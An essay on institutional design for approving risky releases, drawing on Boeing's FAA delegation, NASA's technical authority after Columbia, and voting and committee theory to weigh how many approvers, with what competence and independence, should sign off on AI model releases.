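The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. It had obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of authorized representatives, Boeing employees who exercised a public regulator's authority. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. These figures don't establish that anyone approved an unsafe part.

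The committee also described cases in which representatives had failed to act for the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator. In another case, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some representatives knew this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

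Pressure explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within a few seconds, and they would probably have made some of their errors under any system of approval. The FAA's own engineers were poorly placed to catch those errors, because key FAA staff did not learn that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful in 2016. Boeing's representatives were well informed about MCAS but lacked the FAA engineers' independence. FAA specialists did understand the danger that fragments from a bursting engine posed to the rudder cables, and they wanted better protection, but their managers sided with Boeing.

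The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets company experts act for the FAA, but under new conditions. The FAA must now approve each of these experts. They may contact the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. For a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval.

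These protections have limits. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. As long as the manufacturer employs the approver, it can retaliate against her without changing her formal authority.

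### What the Columbia board found

NASA tried a different solution by placing experts outside the projects they judged. It did so after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck and damaged a wing during the launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames the accident on NASA's organisation as much as on the foam strike. NASA had plenty of safety staff on paper, but they depended on the shuttle programme. Programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's space centres, so they paid the people who were supposed to oversee them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center also had duties to the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

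Safety staff also depended on the programme for analysis because they could not carry out detailed studies of their own. They could either approve the engineers' work without checking it or argue against it in meetings where the engineers nearly always had more information. Giving safety staff a separate budget would have removed the conflict of interest but would not have added to their knowledge of foam.

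The handling of the foam strike involved both problems. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove a danger without the images that might have proved it. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The engineers running the model had only recently taken over the job, and nobody asked their more experienced predecessors in California for help. The safety staff did not step in either.

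NASA had reason to expect these problems. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but gave it no direct authority over safety work elsewhere, and safety staff at the centres still got most of their funding from the programmes. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

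The shuttle programme kept a list of 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers from its safety rules for 3,233 of them, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

### The Navy's example

The board looked mainly to the US Navy for a better arrangement. SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, began two months after the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963. A SUBSAFE project manager can relax a safety requirement only with approval from both the organisation that has the final say on technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, keep technical authority and its funding separate from the managers who worry about cost and schedule.

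At Naval Reactors, the technical experts who own the requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that oversees the engineers. To keep their knowledge up to date, the organisation keeps its director for at least eight years, rotates key headquarters staff through field jobs, and records the reasons behind every technical requirement. If nobody dissents from a proposal, the managers have to examine it critically themselves.

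By 2003 the nuclear Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.

These figures are impressive, but the board chose the three organisations for their success, so it is hard to know which of their features caused it. The rockets in the two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to verification. This kind of independence is also expensive. The Aerospace Corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and had its own laboratories.

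The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nevertheless recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. A technical authority is an expert or group of experts outside a project's chain of command who own its technical requirements and must approve exceptions to them. Only the new body would be able to grant waivers. It would run its own hazard analyses, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and get its funding directly from headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that people under pressure to fly could no longer decide what was normal, a habit that had led NASA to treat foam strikes as routine maintenance.

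### From named experts to engineering departments

At first, NASA gave this authority to individuals. By 2005 its Chief Engineer was issuing warrants to proven experts, and each warrant belonged to the person rather than the job. Three holders covered the shuttle's orbiter, its propulsion and its ground operations, a fourth covered the International Space Station, and others each covered an engineering discipline across the agency. They set technical requirements and approved exceptions. Funding for their work came from a central pool, and they did not report to project managers. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same authority as the programme manager, and headquarters settled disputes between the two.

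This arrangement, which lasted about a year, was probably the closest NASA came to matching authority with knowledge while keeping both independent of the launch schedule. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's Administrator in 2005, wanted clearer lines of responsibility. He complained that some people outside the programmes thought they owned every requirement, including a mission's performance goals. In 2006 NASA began to return technical authority to the engineering departments at its centres.

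Under Griffin's system, three parties had to certify a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough to make it safe, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and safety staff certified that it really had. The change moved authority closer to the engineers who worked on the hardware, but also returned it to departments that supplied engineers to the projects.

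NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain how the agency tried to preserve independence under the new system. The project does not pay the technical authority, and managers in the engineering department sign the authority's performance appraisal. Ordinary engineers on a project cannot serve as its technical authority, because the project pays for their work. This excludes some of the people with the most detailed knowledge, so the technical authority has to consult specialists and present the engineering community's view instead of a personal opinion.

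The technical authority has more power over some decisions than others. If a project wants an exception to one of the technical authority's own requirements, the authority's answer is binding unless someone higher up reverses it. On other decisions, the authority can register a formal dissent, which goes up the hierarchy until somebody resolves it. In the meantime, according to NASA, the project manager may proceed "at risk" after informing the next level, so the work may go ahead before anyone has answered the expert's objection.

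NASA also allowed exceptions to its rules on independence. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* mentions cases in which the programme or project manager has to agree to the technical authority's appointment. With special provisions, the technical authority could also serve as the project's systems engineering manager. NASA considered this compatible with its principle that nobody should grade their own work, but it is hard to see how someone who helps run a project can be fully independent of it.

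NASA itself wasn't sure that it had done what the board asked, so in 2017 it began an internal review, the *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). One outcome was an instruction for the chief financial officer to help develop criteria for funding technical authority independently, due in February 2019. The board's original recommendation had included separate funding, but NASA was still working out how to provide it almost sixteen years after the accident.

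The arrangement changed again in 2026. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) told staff that the Associate Administrator would also become Chief Engineer, and that the directorates running the missions would report to the Administrator instead of the Associate Administrator. He said this would keep the Associate Administrator's advice objective, and cited the Columbia board in support. Separating the Chief Engineer from mission management fits the board's reasoning. But Isaacman also expects the Chief Engineer to strengthen the technical authorities "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", which sounds a lot like the schedule pressure the board wanted to shield them from. He also ordered a review of the technical authorities, to be finished within 60 days, that was supposed to preserve their independence.

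It is hard to tell how well any of these versions has worked. NASA lost no crew between the Columbia accident and the safe return of Artemis II from its flight around the Moon in 2026, but crewed flights are too rare for this to prove much. The history suggests that independence needs constant upkeep. Project managers want experts who are close to the work and quick to answer, and concessions to that wish can weaken independence even though each is reasonable on its own.

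### Accepting a risk is a separate decision

Suppose a company found a fully independent expert who estimated the risk perfectly, and she put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Her expertise would not settle whether the benefits justify that risk, because the answer depends on how we value lives, money and scientific progress, and on who gets the benefits.

The best reply to this objection is that the estimate and the decision can't be fully separated. Saunders wants the benefits of a risky action to exceed its costs by a wide margin, suggesting that benefits of ten times the costs might justify it but 1.1 times would not. Part of that margin allows for errors in the calculation, and only someone who understands the calculation can judge how large those errors might be. The rest reflects his view that causing a disaster is worse than missing a benefit, and an engineer's opinion on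 that counts no more than anyone else's. An executive who hears only "low risk" from the experts is partly relying on their values, because they had to decide how much evidence justified the word "low".

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in force until April 2027, deal with this by separating the roles and then connecting them again. The manager of a programme or project decides whether to accept its residual risk. One named person is accountable for each such decision, never a committee. But the manager also needs the concurrence of the technical authorities for engineering, for safety, and for health and medicine. They have to agree on three points:

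- the technical case behind the decision is sound;
- the manager has the authority to accept a risk of this kind;
- the risk is acceptable, given the agency's priorities on safety, mission success, cost and schedule.

The last point is surprising because it gives technical experts a say in the value judgement. But for human spaceflight, the Administrator sets the overall attitude to risk, and the experts judge whether the manager's decision is consistent with it. If they refuse to concur, the decision moves up one level of management. Even if they concur, the manager must report the accepted risk one level up so that someone can track how the risks add up.

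The people exposed to the danger also have a part in the decision. An official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots, together with their supervisors, must formally consent to the risk on their behalf. The Administrator consents to risks to the general public.

The manager who accepts the risk still has a conflict of interest, because he is also responsible for the schedule and the budget. NASA tries to limit the damage by making him sign a document that gives the case for accepting the risk, the assumptions and the criteria he applied. The project must also check from time to time whether the assumptions still hold. The same rules cover decisions that nobody calls risk acceptance, such as cancelling a planned flight test or relaxing a safety requirement. Under a rule like this, an AI developer that cut short a round of tests to meet a launch date would have to name the person who accepted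 the extra risk.

OpenAI's chief executive can accept a residual risk without the Safety Advisory Group's agreement. NASA's technical authorities cannot make the final decision either, but if they refuse to concur, the manager can no longer make it. NASA's arrangement gives expert knowledge a definite role in accepting risk without letting the experts decide.

### People who bear the risk without agreeing to it

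An astronaut knows that spaceflight is dangerous and can refuse to fly, but someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack had no choice about the risk. The developer's experts and executives have no mandate to accept that risk for her, however well they understand it.

Saunders therefore proposes that people who face a high-risk decision seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for it as circumstances allow. At a minimum, they should involve people with no conflict of interest, and ideally also legislators, the public and other countries. He discusses the first nuclear test, in 1945, which some scientists worried might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, and he could have accepted the test on that evidence. With weaker evidence he would have opposed it, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high.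 Yet Congress knew very little about the project.

He had a similar worry about OpenAI when it was drafting its Preparedness Framework, because the decision lay mainly with the chief executive and it was unclear whether any outsider would have a say. The board's safety committee and the company's agreements with two state attorneys general have since partly addressed this objection, though neither amounts to public consent.

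Economic theory offers some support for giving outsiders more control. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* treats authority as the right to make decisions that harm or benefit others in an organisation. Under certain assumptions, the organisation does best to give control to the party with the most at stake. Suppose a developer wants to test a model for two months before releasing it, while the people it might harm would want four months if they knew the facts. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between its preferred period and the actual one, and outsiders' losses count four times as much because they have more at stake.

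| Who decides | Months of testing | Developer's loss | Outsiders' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Well-informed outsiders | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Outsiders who are wrong by two months, equally often in each direction | 2 or 6 | 8 on average | 16 | 24 on average |
| Both, through a binding contract on the length of testing | 3.6 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 3.2 |

Well-informed outsiders do much better than the developer because they lose more from a wrong decision. But this result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that the parties can agree only on who decides, not on the decision itself. If they could write a binding contract on how long to test, the best compromise would be better than control by either side. A law requiring a fixed set of tests would be a rough substitute for such a contract.

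The paper also covers only the stakeholders of an organisation, one of whom can hold the decision right. The public is a much larger and looser group, and whoever represents it may have her own interests. Members of the public also disagree. For example, a patient waiting for a new drug might want a model released sooner than a bank worried about cyberattacks would.

Information matters most. When one side knows things the other doesn't, who should hold authority depends on how well they communicate. In the illustration, outsiders who misjudge the right test period by two months in either direction do worse than the developer would, by 24 to 16. They could ask the developer for the facts, but a developer that wants a short test has a reason to present them favourably.

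The public cannot approve each model, because most people can't judge the evidence, some of it would be dangerous to publish, and a long consultation would delay a model's benefits as well as its harms. Saunders accepts that lack of time and the danger of leaks can limit how widely a developer consults, but he doesn't think secrecy should automatically take priority. He suggests asking about hypothetical situations before they arise. A legislature could decide now what chance of a mass-casualty attack is tolerable, without seeing confidential test results. The approver would later judge whether a particular model met that standard.

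Dividing control in this way also has some theoretical support. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* finds that splitting control may be more efficient when there are several areas of decision, unless the decisions complement each other. A limit on risk and the method for measuring it are complementary. If a public body set the limit but the developer chose the tests, the developer could make almost any limit easy to meet. The public body would therefore need some control over the measurements too, or at least enough knowledge to notice when they were misleading.

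NASA's rules use a simpler form of representation. The Administrator can consent for the public because the president nominates him, the Senate confirms him, and Congress can hold him accountable. This is a weak form of consent, but the chief executive of an AI company has less basis for consenting on the public's behalf.

### What each objection requires

Because the builders have a conflict of interest, someone else should approve the model, or at least the company should not control the pay and careers of the people who approve it. But this does not justify choosing an approver who cannot follow the evidence. The FAA's engineers had no financial interest in the 737 MAX, but their independence did not help them judge a version of MCAS they had never heard about.

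Accepting a risk involves values, so it should be a separate decision by someone with a mandate to make it. That person still has to understand what she is accepting, including how uncertain the risk estimate is and what would make it wrong. If she signs without understanding this, the engineers who wrote the summary have in effect accepted the risk for her.

Given the position of outsiders, a body outside the company should hold some authority, either to set limits in advance or to take part in individual decisions. Ignorance could do the most harm here, because a body that cannot judge the evidence may approve a dangerous model and give it a legitimacy that the company alone could not.

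## When adding approvers makes the decision worse

Nobody can judge all the evidence about a powerful model, and those who can judge part of it may have reasons to approve too easily. Requiring more people's consent can help a great deal with both problems, but it can also add many delays and hardly any safety. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between these outcomes.

### Two competent reviewers and a coin-flipper

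Suppose a competent reviewer objects to 80 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A colleague has the same record, and their mistakes are independent. If each holds a veto, an unsafe model gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases, so together they block 96 percent of unsafe models. But a safe model now needs both approvals, which it gets only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so they also block 19 percent of safe models.

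The company then gives a veto to a third person, who cannot judge the evidence and objects at random half the time. He therefore stops half of the models the other two would approve. The share of unsafe models blocked rises from 96 to 98 percent, and the share of safe models blocked rises from 19 to 59.5 percent.

Under majority vote, the same three people need two objections to block a model. Both competent reviewers object to an unsafe model 64 percent of the time. Exactly one objects 32 percent of the time, and the third person joins her in half of those cases, so the committee blocks 80 percent of unsafe models. It also blocks 10 percent of safe models, which is 1 percent plus half of 18 percent. These are the same rates as for one competent reviewer working alone, so the coin-flipper has cancelled the benefit of adding the second.

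Adding a third person who always approves, such as an executive who supports every launch, doesn't change the error rates if everyone holds a veto. Under majority vote, however, both competent reviewers must now object to block a model. They both object to 1 percent of safe models and only 64 percent of unsafe ones, so the committee approves the other 36 percent of unsafe models.

| Approvers | Rule | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked |
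|---|---|---|---|
| One competent reviewer | Her decision | 80% | 10% |
| Two competent | Each has a veto | 96% | 19% |
| Two competent, one random | Each has a veto | 98% | 59.5% |
| Two competent, one random | Majority | 80% | 10% |
| Two competent, one who always approves | Each has a veto | 96% | 19% |
| Two competent, one who always approves | Majority | 64% | 1% |
| Three competent | Each has a veto | 99.2% | 27.1% |
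| Three competent | Majority | 89.6% | 2.8% |

An approver who cannot follow a safety report may react instead to how confident the presenter sounded, or to a news story about some other model. If those things are unrelated to the danger, the approver's objections are effectively random.

### When larger groups judge better

The last row of the table shows that three competent people voting by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a general version of this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his theorem applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties),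 and that probability approaches certainty.

If each member of a group is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98 percent. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35 percent of the time. Adding people makes a group's decisions worse when its members are wrong more often than right.

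Adding people to a group can make its majority decisions worse when they are less competent than the existing members. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. Although both newcomers are better than chance, they can outvote the expert when she is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Adding a less competent member lowers the group's average competence but also makes it easier to outvote individual errors, and either effect can be larger.

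A company could avoid the problem by giving people's votes different weights. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see what serves it. One of their examples is a firm whose management consists of the heads of production, marketing and personnel. If a person is right with probability p, the weight of her vote should be:

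log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, someone who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. Six people at 60 percent would all have to agree to outvote one person at 90 percent. Someone who is right half the time gets log(1), which is zero. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the group does best to count their vote toward the opposite option.

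This rule assumes that the judgements are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*). It is also designed only to minimise the number of errors, whereas in a safety decision one kind of error is much worse than the other. But the result about the coin-flipper holds however we value the two errors. The competent reviewer objects to 80 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, so her objection multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by eight, while an objection from the coin-flipper leaves those odds unchanged.

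Setting the weights also requires knowing how competent each person is. Berend and Kontorovich show that when this must be estimated from each expert's past answers, no rule is best for every possible level of competence. If the records are very short, they suggest giving each expert a weight equal to the share of past answers that were right, minus one half, so an expert who got three out of four right would have a weight of 0.25. This rule is cautious and cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert. An AI developer has even less evidence, because it seldom learns whether a model it blocked would have been dangerous. Giving a virologist 2.7 votes and a security engineer 1.9 would be false precision. The company can still ask whether it has any reason to expect a proposed approver's objections to coincide with real dangers.

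### What each error costs

Requiring more approvals makes a company release fewer unsafe models but also reject more safe ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off by comparing two ways of organizing people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy, any one unit can accept it. Two competent reviewers with vetoes form a small hierarchy, which blocks 96 percent of unsafe models and 19 percent of safe ones. If either could approve a release alone, they would form a polyarchy and block only 64 percent of unsafe models and 1 percent of safe ones. An AI company can become a polyarchy unintentionally, for instance if a team refused by one reviewer can take the same proposal to another.

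In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz add committees, which can require any number of votes, to the comparison and ask how large each body should be. Their calculation includes the resources used in evaluation, such as people's time. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that hierarchies and polyarchies are usually somewhat inefficient because another rule would do better. For a safety decision, the choice of rule depends mainly on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to block a safe model.

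Suppose that one proposed model in ten is unsafe, that blocking a safe model is a loss of 1, and that releasing an unsafe model is a loss of C. A second competent reviewer with a veto prevents 16 percent of unsafe releases and blocks another 9 percent of safe models. The gain is 0.1 × 0.16 × C and the loss is 0.9 × 0.09, so the second reviewer is worth adding when C is above about 5. That threshold rises quickly, to about 23 for a third competent reviewer and about 103 for a fourth.

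The coin-flipper's veto in place of the third reviewer's prevents 2 percent of unsafe releases and blocks another 40.5 percent of safe models. It pays when:

C > (0.9 × 0.405) / (0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 182

If only one model in a hundred is unsafe, the figure is about 2,000.

A defender of the extra veto could reply that these numbers are not very high. Delaying a product by a few months may well do less than 1/182 as much damage as the severe harms that OpenAI's policy covers. If false alarms do so little damage, even a random veto seems worth having.

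But adding the coin-flipper is never the best choice. When one model in ten is unsafe, a model that both competent reviewers have approved still has about one chance in 183 of being unsafe. If C is above 182, releasing such a model does more harm than good on average, so the company should hold back all of them instead of a random half. If C is below 182, it should release them all.

The company could also ask the two competent reviewers to object more readily. Suppose each reviewer's estimates of danger have normally distributed errors, with the same spread for safe and unsafe models. A reviewer who objects readily enough to stop 86 percent of unsafe models would then stop about 15 percent of safe ones. Two such reviewers with vetoes block 98 percent of unsafe models, the same as with the coin-flipper, but only 28 percent of safe ones instead of 59.5 percent. This stricter standard is worthwhile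 once C is above about 39. It also takes less time than adding the coin-flipper, since nobody has to brief a third person.

These calculations count a blocked model as lost, but a real team would usually come back with more evidence. That makes a false alarm from a competent reviewer even less harmful, because she can say what evidence would satisfy her. The coin-flipper can't say this, and if the team may simply resubmit, his veto stops protecting anyone, because he will eventually approve the unsafe model, as long as the other two still approve it.

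### Why an uninformed approver may do best to abstain

When an approver knows that she cannot judge the evidence, even a cautious guess can be worse than abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why. It studies elections in which some voters know which option is better and others don't, and in which voting takes no money, time or effort.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost may be high or low. Everyone who isn't a partisan wants the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The uninformed voters believe there is a 90 percent chance that it is high, so they favor the status quo. But a vote matters only if it changes the result, and an uninformed vote for the status quo can do that only when the status quo is the wrong choice. This is because the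 informed voters already choose the status quo if the cost is high, and vote against it only if the cost is low.

Switching to the alternative doesn't help, because if all the uninformed voters did so, they could outvote informed voters who knew that the cost was high. Even though the uninformed voters are 90 percent sure which option is better, they do best to abstain and let the informed voters decide.

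In *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, participants behaved as if they knew about the problem and adjusted for it, though not completely, and some adjusted more than others. Turnout and the quality of the group's decisions closely matched the theory.

The advice to abstain depends on the informed voters wanting the same things as the uninformed one, so it would be naive to abstain in favour of an expert who stands to gain from a launch.

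Sign-off lists that require everyone's consent also make abstention difficult, because withholding a signature blocks the release. An approver's answer matters only if everyone else has approved, and in the earlier example a model with two competent approvals has one chance in 183 of being unsafe. Unless C is above 182, it is sensible for her to sign. A conscientious approver who knows her limits therefore signs everything, much like the rubber-stamping superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. Her signature doesn't change which models the company releases, but outsiders may take it for evidence of a check.

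### Several signatures on one summary

So far we have assumed that competent reviewers make independent mistakes. In practice they often read the same report, and a flaw in it can mislead all of them at once. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the members of all courtroom juries and many expert panels respond to a shared body of evidence, so their votes are not independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. Separate offices and secret ballots don't solve this, because they only stop people from influencing one another.

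Suppose every reviewer relies on the same summary, and for one unsafe model in five, the summary leaves out the danger. Each reviewer then objects 10 percent of the time, as she would for a safe model. For the other unsafe models the summary is clear, and each reviewer objects 97.5 percent of the time. Each still catches 80 percent of unsafe models overall, so her individual record would not reveal the problem. But two reviewers with vetoes block only 84 percent of unsafe models, compared with 96 percent if their errors were independent.

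Adding more reviewers barely addresses the cause. Ten reviewers with vetoes would block 93 percent of unsafe models, but also 65 percent of safe ones. When the summary hides the danger, reviewers object only as often as they would to a safe model, so each additional expert just adds another chance of a random objection. A majority vote would never catch much more than 80 percent of unsafe models, however many people took part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem in which a very large group is only as reliable as the facts it has to go on.

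A company that can afford one more reviewer may therefore benefit more from someone who reads the raw test transcripts than from another person who reads the summary. It could also collect written opinions before the reviewers meet. Discussion gives each reviewer more information, but it also makes their judgements more alike, and a confident first speaker can lead the others to adopt the same opinion.

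### Leaving it to the others

People may also work less carefully when they know others are checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The classic evidence comes from an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. When participants believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent when they believed one other person was listening and 31 percent when they believed four others were.

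These percentages come from students facing a sudden emergency, so they don't carry over to safety sign-off, where an executive has a report to read and her name on a form. But the reason for the effect seems to apply, since an approver who skips a long appendix can tell herself that two colleagues will have read it.

A modest drop in each reviewer's care would wipe out the benefit of adding a second one. If sharing the job made each reviewer catch 55 percent of unsafe models instead of 80, two reviewers who could each veto a release would together catch about 80 percent, the same as one careful reviewer alone. NASA's rule that one named person accepts each risk is a sensible precaution. An AI company could similarly name one approver who is responsible for reading the full test results.

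An approver who always signs is therefore less harmless than she appears in the table. Her presence may make the competent reviewers a little less careful, even though it doesn't change the outcome directly.

### The proposal for four vetoes at OpenAI

In December 2023, just after OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a system of multiple vetoes for the company. In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, he counts four groups involved in the decision: the preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board.

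He objected that the framework treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way. In his view, all four groups should have to approve a risky deployment, or further development of a model past a checkpoint. He expected them to use the veto sparingly, since people can disagree with a decision without thinking it bad enough to block. He also wanted each group to have an emergency button that would halt work immediately.

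The proposal's effect depends heavily on what the groups can judge and where they get their information. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

| The four groups, each with a veto | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All competent and independent | 99.8% | 34.4% |
| Two competent, two objecting at random | 99% | 79.8% |
| Two competent, two always approving | 96% | 19% |
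| All competent, but relying on one flawed summary | 87% | 34.4% |

The top row is unlikely at OpenAI, because the other three groups relied on the preparedness team's reports. The advisory group read them first, and leadership and the board then saw them together with the group's advice. If the preparedness team overlooked a danger, the others would probably miss it too. Mowshowitz points out that no small team can discover everything a model can do the way the whole internet will after release. This limits all four groups, and giving them vetoes doesn't change it. He also suggested adding outsiders to the advisory group, which might do more to make the judgements independent.

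Because the proposal reserves vetoes for serious cases, a board that couldn't follow the evidence would be more likely to approve everything than to object at random. If so, the main risk is that two of the four signatures would mean little, and constant deadlock is less likely.

Mowshowitz says his arrangement would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers at the time could advise against launching but not block it. It might have done so if the engineers who worked on the joint had held the veto. Thiokol's head of engineering changed his mind under pressure, so a veto held by him might not have stopped the launch.

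The forum post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations* suggests a narrower version, with vetoes only for the chair of the advisory group and the head of the preparedness team. This version does better on the arithmetic, since both would probably understand the evidence, though one would still rely heavily on the other's work. But a reader commenting on the post points out that a veto also changes who gets the job, which the arithmetic leaves out. A chief executive who would appoint a stubborn critic as an adviser might choose someone more agreeable if the position could block a launch. The reader would prefer someone who spots problems and has to persuade others over someone who can veto but spots nothing.

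This is a good reason to set the rules for appointing and dismissing a veto-holder when creating the veto. It is a weaker reason against having the veto, because the chief executive can also ignore the stubborn critic.

### What a new approver can add

An extra veto can improve decisions even when its holder knows nothing the others don't. Suppose a competent reviewer can only advise an executive who wants to launch, and the executive dismisses half of her objections, whether or not they are right. The company then blocks 40 percent of unsafe models and 5 percent of safe ones. Giving her a veto raises those figures to 80 and 10 percent. The calculations about voting weights don't include this benefit because they assume everyone has the same aims.

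Extra approvers also help if a small group comes under the influence of the people it is supposed to check. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a reviewer has become so loyal to the product team, or so afraid of losing her job, that she approves everything. Alone, she would block 64 percent of unsafe models on average. Two reviewers who each face this risk independently would block 87 percent. If the same manager decides both their careers, they may well give in together, which would lower the figure to 77 percent. A second approver in the same department therefore helps much less than one whose pay and promotion depend on somebody else.

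People also have different blind spots. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* uses a computer model of jurors who share reasons. In the model, equal representation can help when subgroups have different information. If one subgroup has particularly strong evidence, the jury may need that subgroup's participation to reach the right verdict. Diversity can also stop a jury from going over the same information repeatedly.

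Majority voting works well when several people judge the same question, but very badly when specialists each judge a different one. Suppose each unsafe model has just one of three dangers, such as biological misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control. Three specialists, one for each danger, each detect 80 percent of the cases in their own field and object to 10 percent of all other models. If each has a veto, they block 84 percent of unsafe models and 27 percent of safe ones. If they vote by majority, they block only 15 percent of unsafe models, because the one person who understands the danger is usually outvoted by two colleagues who see nothing wrong.

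### Narrowing, extending and limiting approval

A company should consider removing an approver if she objects to safe models at least as often as to dangerous ones. It can partly test this by giving her old safety reports, some with planted flaws, and seeing which she rejects. It should usually also remove someone who signs everything, because her signature adds no protection and may encourage others to check less. The same applies to someone who repeats a colleague's opinion, unless her job is to stop others from overriding that colleague.

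The case for removing approvers is weaker when nobody knows who is competent. Managers who want a quick launch have an incentive to call their critics unqualified, and any proxy for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers also hold that a group owes the people it excludes strong proof of their incompetence. That argument is about citizens in a democracy, and a company has no duty to give every employee a vote. But the company should have evidence beyond a job title, and someone other than the project's leader should make the decision.

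Adding an approver makes most sense when the company has one competent reviewer and can find a second who uses different evidence or answers to a different boss. By the earlier figures, the second reviewer is worth adding if missing a danger is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true of a catastrophe. By the time it considers a fourth reviewer, the company should ask whether the money would do more good if spent on better tests. It should also prefer approvers who can explain what would change their minds, since their false alarms do the least harm.

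Many people who should not approve a whole release can judge some part of it. A lawyer may know whether a release meets the company's legal duties but have no idea whether a sandbox is secure. If she holds a general veto and guesses about technical safety, she is the coin-flipper, and the company blocks 59.5 percent of safe models. If she may instead object only on legal grounds, and does so for 5 percent of the lawful releases that reach her, she and two competent safety reviewers together block 23 percent of safe, lawful models. That is only four points more than the safety reviewers block alone, and the company also gets a check on legal compliance.

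The limit would work only if an objection had to name the duty the release would breach. The form should also state what her signature covers, so that nobody later reads it as approval of the safety tests. If she suspects a test is misleading, she can tell the reviewers who can check it, without blocking the release herself.

The same approach suits the executive or board member who accepts the residual risk. Condorcet's theorem and its successors apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a model can evade a monitor. Accepting a risk is partly a value judgement, so an executive who knows no virology is not necessarily deciding at random, as long as the specialists have first approved the risk estimate and she doesn't replace it with her own guess.

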